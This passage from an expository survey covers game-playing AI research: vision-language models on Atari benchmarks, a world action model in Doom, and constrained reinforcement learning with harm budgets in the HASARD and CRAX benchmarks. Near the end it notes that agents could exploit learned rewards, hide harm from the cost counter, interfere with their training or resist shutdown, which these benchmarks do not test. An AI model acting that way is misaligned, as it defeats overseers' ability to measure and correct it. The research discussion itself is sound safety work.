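Limited computing power is a separate problem from limited practice. In *Recurrent Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Have to Be Slow*, Clark, Evers and Hare (2025) trained an agent on the usual 200 million frames in less than a day on one desktop computer. The agent's memory covers 160 past observations. A fixed image-recognition network summarises each observation once, so the agent doesn't reprocess them at every update. Adding this memory raised the interquartile mean across the Atari games by 35.6%. It also helped greatly in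 ViZDoom's Take Cover, but made no difference in some other tasks, probably because they don't require memory.

### Vision-language models in 20 Atari games

A vision-language model, such as Gemini or GPT-5.4, takes in images and text and replies in text. It can attempt a game without having been trained to play it, because its training data included a great deal about games and it can take written instructions as input.

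*AtariBench* tests these models on 20 games that depend on fast movement. Each request to the model includes the rules, the current frame, the last three turns and the last three turns that earned or lost points. The model writes a short thought and then one to ten actions, each lasting a tenth of a second. The game pauses while the model decides. Each model plays every game ten times, for 30 seconds each time, without sticky actions. The paper gives the ALE's speed as 30 frames a second, but the console runs at 60, so each run may cover only 15 seconds of ordinary play.

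The models included Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, DeepSeek V3.1 and GLM 5.1. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 ranked highest on average, and random play came near the bottom. The results were uneven, as the scores below for four of the models show.

| Model | Breakout | Air Raid | Pac-Man | Fishing Derby |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.5 | 225 | 31.6 | −8.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.7 | 300 | 11.9 | −7.2 |
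| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.3 | 255 | 18.0 | −9.0 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 3.9 | 218 | 13.9 | −8.0 |

For 16 of the games, the researchers could also test specialised agents that other people had trained with a version of PPO. These agents came first in 14. Each had trained on the game it played, so the result shows that practice still beat general knowledge in these games, not that the specialised agents learn better.

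#### Where the models went wrong

To find the cause of the low scores, the researchers wrote questions about frames from ten of the games. The questions covered what was on the screen or where it was, which way an object was moving, and which action was best next. Researchers could set how much a model reasoned before answering.

| Model and reasoning effort | Objects and positions | Motion | Next action |
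|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low | 100% | 69% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high | 100% | 60% | 80% |
| GPT-5.4, low | 91% | 74% | 94% |
| GPT-5.4, high | 91% | 73% | 83% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, high | 65% | 72% | 67% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol, high | 88% | 93% | 98% |

Most of the models had more trouble with motion than with objects, and more reasoning didn't reliably help. Results from GPT-5.6-Sol, a newer model that did not play the games, suggest that the weakness with motion was already shrinking. The AtariBench scores therefore probably understate what the strongest models of late 2026 could do.

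GPT-5.6-Sol judged 300 turns played by Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and found mistakes in 106 of them. Errors about motion accounted for 41, poor decisions or control for 27, errors about relative position for 19, and failures to recognise objects for 15. In one Breakout turn, the ball was moving down and to the left, but Gemini 3.1 Pro described it as moving down and to the right, then moved the paddle right five times. The judge can also make mistakes, so the exact counts are uncertain.

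Some position errors came from old frames. In Freeway, GPT-5.4 placed a car to the right of the chicken after the car had already passed to the left. The researchers asked the models again about 28 such cases. Eleven answers still contained a position error when the models had the full history, compared with three when they had only the current frame.

Long histories caused another problem. When Gemini 2.5 Flash received the whole Breakout game as one growing conversation, it did nothing in 48.8% of its later turns, even though new frames kept arriving. With the shorter history, the figure was 0.7%.

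### GameWAM in Doom

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GameWAM*, started from a large pretrained network that generates video and trained it to predict both the next frames of a game and the player's keyboard and mouse actions. They call this a world action model. At each step it plans 16 actions, carries out the first eight, and plans again from the new screen. It can skip generating future frames during play, but learning to predict them still seems to help. In a set of Minecraft tasks, the average success rate fell from 50.7% to 35.7% when the researchers left frame prediction out of training.

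GameWAM also played four ViZDoom maps: Defend the Center, Defend the Line and two in which the agent moves around and fights. Across 50 episodes on each map, it earned a higher average reward than Game-TARS, a model trained on many different games, and did about as well as or better than the other multimodal agents.

These results are weak evidence that GameWAM could play Doom on an unfamiliar map. It learned from recordings of expert reinforcement-learning agents playing the same four maps, and it received its position, heading and health as numbers. In one recorded game it took damage, went to collect a medical kit and returned to the fight, but it could have learned this from the experts.

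GameWAM generates its actions from random noise. In early tests, the agent sometimes kept turning on the spot when the researchers reused the same noise for every plan. When they replaced only the slowly varying part of the noise, the turning followed the replacement in 94.8% of trials. Drawing new noise for each plan largely stopped the turning, though each plan still depends on the noise it starts from.

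### The clock, the tools and what the model already knows

Pausing the game removes reaction time from the test. In AtariBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro made about 140 requests per run, or one for every 0.2 seconds of play. If each answer took five seconds, a 30-second game would last nearly 12 minutes. The ALE normally waits for reinforcement learning agents too, but a person at a console gets no such pauses. Because the game waits, a low score can't be due to slow responses, so it is better evidence that the model has trouble seeing the game or choosing actions. It also means that a high score wouldn't show that the model could play at normal speed.

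The software around a model also affects its score. In Breakout, Gemini 3 Flash averaged 3.7 points when it could choose up to ten actions at a time and 4.6 when it had to choose one, which put it level with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 2.3 points to 1.5 without written notices of points and lost lives, because it sometimes didn't detect that it had to serve a new ball.

In *SpeedrunBench*, Fujinuma, Kamahori and colleagues (2026) asked models to finish games as fast as possible. In one setting the models played live. In another they wrote a complete list of button presses, replayed it, received the result and edited the list, up to 200 times. On one level, five of six models produced a list that finished at least 3.8 times faster than a run GPT-5.6-Sol had played live, and they didn't need to see the screen. Like the Brute's memorised sequences, such a list works only because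 the game responds identically every time, so the score measures search and editing more than skill at reacting to a game.

Prior knowledge is harder to control. *OmniGameArena* (Lin, Qian and colleagues, 2026) showed a model screenshots from three earlier sets of games, and the model recognised between 67% and 100% of the games. It recognised none of the 12 games that the researchers had built, but could still describe the rules of half of them. A model therefore cannot recall a known strategy for a new game, but it can make good guesses based on similar games.

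The models in AtariBench received instructions for every game, and only one of the 106 mistakes came from misunderstanding the task or its rules. A DQN agent gets no instructions, so its Breakout score reflects what it learned through practice, while a vision-language model's score reflects how well it applies what it already knows. Fujinuma and colleagues tried to measure the effect of a game's fame by pairing well-known games with less documented ones, such as Super Mario Bros. with the open-source SuperTux. The paired games also have different levels and controls, so a difference in scores could have other causes.

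## 2025: Learning in Doom under a limit on harm

A game score is a single number, so an agent can make up for harm by earning more points. Suppose each useful item is worth one point. An agent that collects 50 items and damages nothing gets the same score as one that collects 60 and loses 10 points for the damage it does. Many Atari games take no points away for a lost life, so it is even harder to judge harm from their scores. Researchers therefore have to measure harm separately.

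They seldom did this with Atari games. *Trial without Error* (2017) points out that nobody minds if an agent dies millions of times while learning a game.

### Catastrophes in Atari games

*Trial without Error* therefore defined certain outcomes as catastrophes. In Pong, the catastrophe was the paddle coming close to the bottom of the screen, which is harmless in the ordinary game. A human overseer watched for imminent catastrophes and substituted a safer action. The experiments used only catastrophes that a last-moment correction can prevent. Losing a point in Pong would not qualify, because the decisive mistake may come hundreds of frames earlier.

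Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues studied why a DQN agent keeps repeating fatal mistakes, even when they carry a large penalty, in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (2016). Once the agent avoids a catastrophe, examples of that catastrophe drop out of its replay buffer, the network's estimates drift, and the agent eventually tries the fatal action again. In a toy game, the player earned more reward the higher it stood on a hill, but died if it went over the edge at the top. DQN quickly learned to stop in time, but with more training it went back to walking uphill regardless of its position.

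Their remedy, intrinsic fear, adds a second network F that estimates the probability of a catastrophe within the next few steps. After each catastrophe, the program files the last few screens before it as dangerous and the earlier ones as safe, then trains F on equal numbers of both. It never discards the dangerous examples. The Q-learning target becomes

target = r + γ max q(s′, a′) − λ F(s′)

The fear factor λ was 0.5 in the Atari games, so a next screen with an 80% chance of leading to a catastrophe lowered the target by 0.4. F has to signal danger early enough for the agent to avoid it. In a task of balancing a pole on a cart, some early agents failed because F signalled danger only in the last five moves, when the pole was already certain to fall.

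Lipton and colleagues proved that an accurate F lowers the score only slightly if the best policy is seldom near danger. If that policy is near danger at most 1% of the time and λ is 0.5, the loss is at most 0.005 per step, with rewards between 0 and 1. The condition is less likely to hold in a game like Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has to jump over a skull to reach the first key.

They tested intrinsic fear in three Atari games, counting each lost life, or each collision with a car in Freeway, as a catastrophe. In Asteroids the agent scored more than DQN and died less. In Freeway it learned to cross the road within a few thousand episodes, while DQN never scored. In Seaquest it scored more than DQN but died about as often. The researchers suspect it had found a way of playing that earned enough extra points to make up for the lost lives.

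Other researchers tried to block dangerous actions outright. Giacobbe and Kroening (2021), in *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience*, defined safety conditions for several games and found that the best available agents reliably met very few of them, and that every agent violated several critical ones. Their shield uses the emulator to look a limited number of steps ahead and rejects actions that would lead to a violation. This made all the agents safer on several conditions. *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* (2023) describes a shield that looks ahead in a learned world model instead of the emulator, which gives up the strict guarantees of earlier shields.

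### A budget for harm

The Seaquest result illustrates a weakness of fixed penalties. The fear factor sets a price for each catastrophe, but the number of catastrophes depends on what the agent can gain by paying it. Constrained reinforcement learning lets the designer set a limit on the amount of harm instead. At each step the environment returns a cost as well as a reward, and the problem is to find the policy π that will

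maximise J(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d

J(π) is the expected return, C(π) is the expected total cost of an episode, and d is the cost budget. An agent with a budget of 5 gains nothing by reducing its expected cost from 4 to 3, and no amount of reward justifies an expected cost of 6.

A common way to solve this is the Lagrangian method, named after the mathematician Joseph-Louis Lagrange. It combines the two quantities using a penalty weight λ:

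L = J(π) − λ (C(π) − d)

Training alternates between two updates. The first improves the policy on L with an ordinary algorithm such as PPO. The second compares the latest average cost with the budget and adjusts the weight:

λ ← max(0, λ + K (C − d))

The weight λ rises while the agent is over budget and falls while it is under, at a speed set by K. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes λ as a learned penalty for violating the limit. According to *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025), the agent may exceed the budget during learning if λ starts too small, and may learn too slowly if it starts too large.

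Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, found that costs swung back and forth or overshot the limit in most of the simulated robot tasks they tried. The penalty weight is a running total of past excesses, so it keeps rising until the cost is back within the limit. By then the weight is higher than it needs to be, and the agent becomes too cautious. The weight then slowly falls, and the cost can climb over the limit again.

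They borrowed a solution from engineering, the proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller, which also runs devices such as thermostats. PPO with this controller is called PPOPID. It calculates the weight from three quantities:

λ = max(0, K_P (C − d) + K_I S + K_D R)

The first term responds to the current excess. S is a running total of past excesses, and this total can't go below zero. Using S alone gives the ordinary Lagrangian method. R is the rise in cost since the last round, or zero if the cost fell, so the weight can increase before the agent reaches the limit.

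The table gives an invented example with a budget of 5. Both weights start at 0.20 after a round with a cost of 15. K and K_I are 0.01, and the other two settings are 0.02.

| Average cost this round | Ordinary Lagrangian weight | PID weight |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 0.29 | 0.31 |

The PID weight jumps while the cost is high and drops as soon as it improves. In the last row the cost is still within budget, but it has doubled, so the PID weight goes up while the ordinary one goes down. (In real training the two weights would also lead to different costs.)

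Stooke and colleagues could also stop the swings by making the ordinary method react faster, but the weight then jumped between extremes and the agent earned less. The proportional term damped the swings with little loss of reward. *Saute RL* (2022), however, reports no significant difference between the PID version and an ordinary Lagrangian method, even after a lot of tuning. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) proposes a controller that also estimates and compensates for disturbances, and treats the ordinary and PID rules as special cases.

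### Six Doom tasks with a separate count of harm

In 2025 Tristan Tomilin, Meng Fang and Mykola Pechenizkiy published HASARD ("Harnessing Safe Reinforcement Learning with Doom"), a set of ViZDoom scenarios for testing these methods. They used ViZDoom's scripting to define rewards and costs, and trained their agents with Sample Factory. The agent receives only the first-person image. According to the *HASARD* page on PyPI, where the software is distributed, an agent can easily earn high rewards in these tasks if it ignores the budget.

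| Scenario | Task | What counts as cost |
|---|---|---|
| Armament Burden | Collect weapons and carry them back to the start | Carrying more than the weight limit |
| Detonator's Dilemma | Blow up explosive barrels | Hurting bystanders or itself |
| Volcanic Venture | Collect items on platforms above lava | Touching the lava |
| Precipice Plunge | Climb down a deep cave | Damage from falls |
| Collateral Damage | Hit enemies with a rocket launcher | Hurting bystanders |
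| Remedy Rush | Collect items that restore health | Picking up harmful items |

Each scenario has three difficulty levels, and the higher ones add new elements and rules. In a stricter setting, any error brings an immediate penalty in the game. The software can replace the ordinary picture with one that marks the objects or shows only distances. The Farama Foundation lists HASARD among ViZDoom's third-party environments.

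The researchers compared six methods, all based on PPO. Ordinary PPO ignores the cost, and PPOCost subtracts it from the reward. PPOLag uses the ordinary Lagrangian method, and PPOPID uses the controller. PPOSauté adds the remaining budget to the agent's observation, so the agent can become more careful as the budget runs out. P3O increases a penalty when the agent exceeds the budget, without learning λ through a separate update. The researchers trained each method for 500 million steps, with five runs from different random seeds.

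### The price of safety in Remedy Rush

On level 1 of Remedy Rush, PPO earned an average reward of 50.78 and incurred a cost of 52.44, while PPOPID earned 38.19 and incurred a cost of 4.90. PPO ranks higher on reward alone, but PPOPID incurred 91% less cost with about a quarter less reward.

If a single score subtracts the cost with some fixed weight λ, the two policies tie when

50.78 − 52.44 λ = 38.19 − 4.90 λ

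λ = (50.78 − 38.19) / (52.44 − 4.90) = 12.59 / 47.54 ≈ 0.26

PPO scores higher than PPOPID with a weight of 0.2 (40.3 to 37.2), but lower with a weight of 0.3 (35.0 to 36.7). A designer could not have worked out the weight at which the ranking reverses before training both agents, and it would be different in another scenario. A budget is easier to choose because the designer decides how much harm is acceptable, regardless of how many points the harm would bring.

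On level 3, agents earned less reward while staying safe. Training on the easier levels first raised the reward on the hardest level from 6.65 to 18.82. An agent that starts on the hardest level has to learn the task and its dangers at the same time, and a rising penalty may discourage it from exploring before it has learned how to earn reward.

The researchers also mapped where agents spent their time at different stages of training. The maps showed an overcautious phase, which a final score would not show, in which agents restricted their movement more than safety required. The likely cause is the delay in the Lagrangian method, since a weight that rose during an agent's early mistakes can remain high after those mistakes stop.

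### The same methods on simulated robots

*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) moved from Doom to simulated robots with more realistic physics. It has eight tasks with three levels each, including walking under a low ceiling and pushing a block while avoiding hazards. The simulation runs entirely on a graphics card, which made it practical to train every method ten times for 500 million steps. The paper added two methods to the six from HASARD. FOCOPS limits how far each update can move the policy, and CRPO tries to increase reward when the agent is within the harm limit and to reduce harm when it is not.

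| Method | Within budget | Highest reward within budget, out of 24 |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12% | 2 |
| PPOCost | 50% | 1 |
| PPOLag | 96% | 2 |
| PPOPID | 79% | 1 |
| PPOSauté | 25% | 1 |
| P3O | 71% | 8 |
| FOCOPS | 83% | 6 |
| CRPO | 58% | 3 |

PPOLag kept to the budget most reliably but seldom earned much reward. P3O most often had the highest reward among the safe agents, but it exceeded the budget in more than a quarter of the tests. PPOPID did well in Remedy Rush but was less reliable in these tests than PPOLag, the simpler method it was meant to improve.

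The ranking also depends on settings unrelated to safety. On the block-pushing task, PPOLag, PPOPID and P3O earned rewards between 25 and 34 when PPO's limit on policy changes was 30%. Lowering the limit to 10% raised their rewards to about 81, which put them ahead of FOCOPS.

Tomilin and colleagues also measured how the number of runs affects the uncertainty of the average result. With three runs, the 95% confidence interval extended about 40% above and below the average. With five, the number used in HASARD, it extended 22%, and further runs narrowed it only slightly. These figures may differ in Doom, but small gaps between methods in HASARD are probably not reliable.

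Training on easier levels first helped in some robot tasks, including walking under the ceiling, but made no difference in one where the robot had to reach goals among hazards. The large gain in HASARD may therefore not carry over to other tasks.

### What a cost budget leaves out

The budget limits the average cost, so it permits some very bad episodes. Suppose the budget in Remedy Rush were 25 and an agent could only play like PPO or like PPOPID. It could stay within budget while playing like PPO in 42% of episodes, which would average a cost of 52. For a car, the worst episodes may matter more than the average. In a simulated driving task in *Saute RL*, the PID-Lagrangian agent had an average cost of 13.72, but the worst 1% of its episodes each had a cost of at least 83.

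These methods also allow harm during training, since they raise the penalty only after the agent has caused some. A robot that learned this way among people could injure someone long before it had a safe policy. Tomilin and colleagues tracked such harm by averaging the excess cost over all of training. In a task where a humanoid robot must keep below a speed limit, P3O exceeded the budget by more than 100% on average, although its final policy was safe. PPOPID had smaller excesses than PPOLag wherever either went over budget, which is some evidence that the controller works as Stooke and colleagues intended.

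Somebody also has to define the cost. In HASARD the game's code identifies the harmful items and the bystanders, so it can count every mistake. A household robot would need another way to detect harm, and any harm its designer forgot to include would not be counted. If the cost were based on people's judgements, it could have the same kinds of errors as the learned rewards that Atari agents exploited. HASARD does not test for this, because its costs are correct by definition.

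It also leaves other safety problems untested. The agents can't hide harm from the program that counts it, interfere with their training or resist being switched off. An agent that stayed within the limit on harm in Remedy Rush could still do any of these things if it had the opportunity. The main results also don't show whether an agent would remain safe if the game's colours or rules changed after training, as they did in the tests with modified Atari games.

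Doom's physics is crude. The agent presses buttons to move and never has to keep its balance or control a heavy arm, so a policy that avoids lava in Volcanic Venture would be of little direct use to a robot.

HASARD justifies its benchmark mainly as a test of vision and judgement. It argues that people rely largely on sight to move around safely, but that earlier vision-based 3D safety tests involved only simple navigation. In its tasks, an agent has to judge distances, predict where bystanders will go and decide whether an item is worth the risk. The robot experiments give some support to using a simpler world. When the robots had to learn from camera images, no method, not even PPO with no harm budget, learned anything useful in five of the eight tasks. Researchers can't study how an agent trades reward against harm in a task it can't learn, but agents can learn the Doom tasks from the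 screen.
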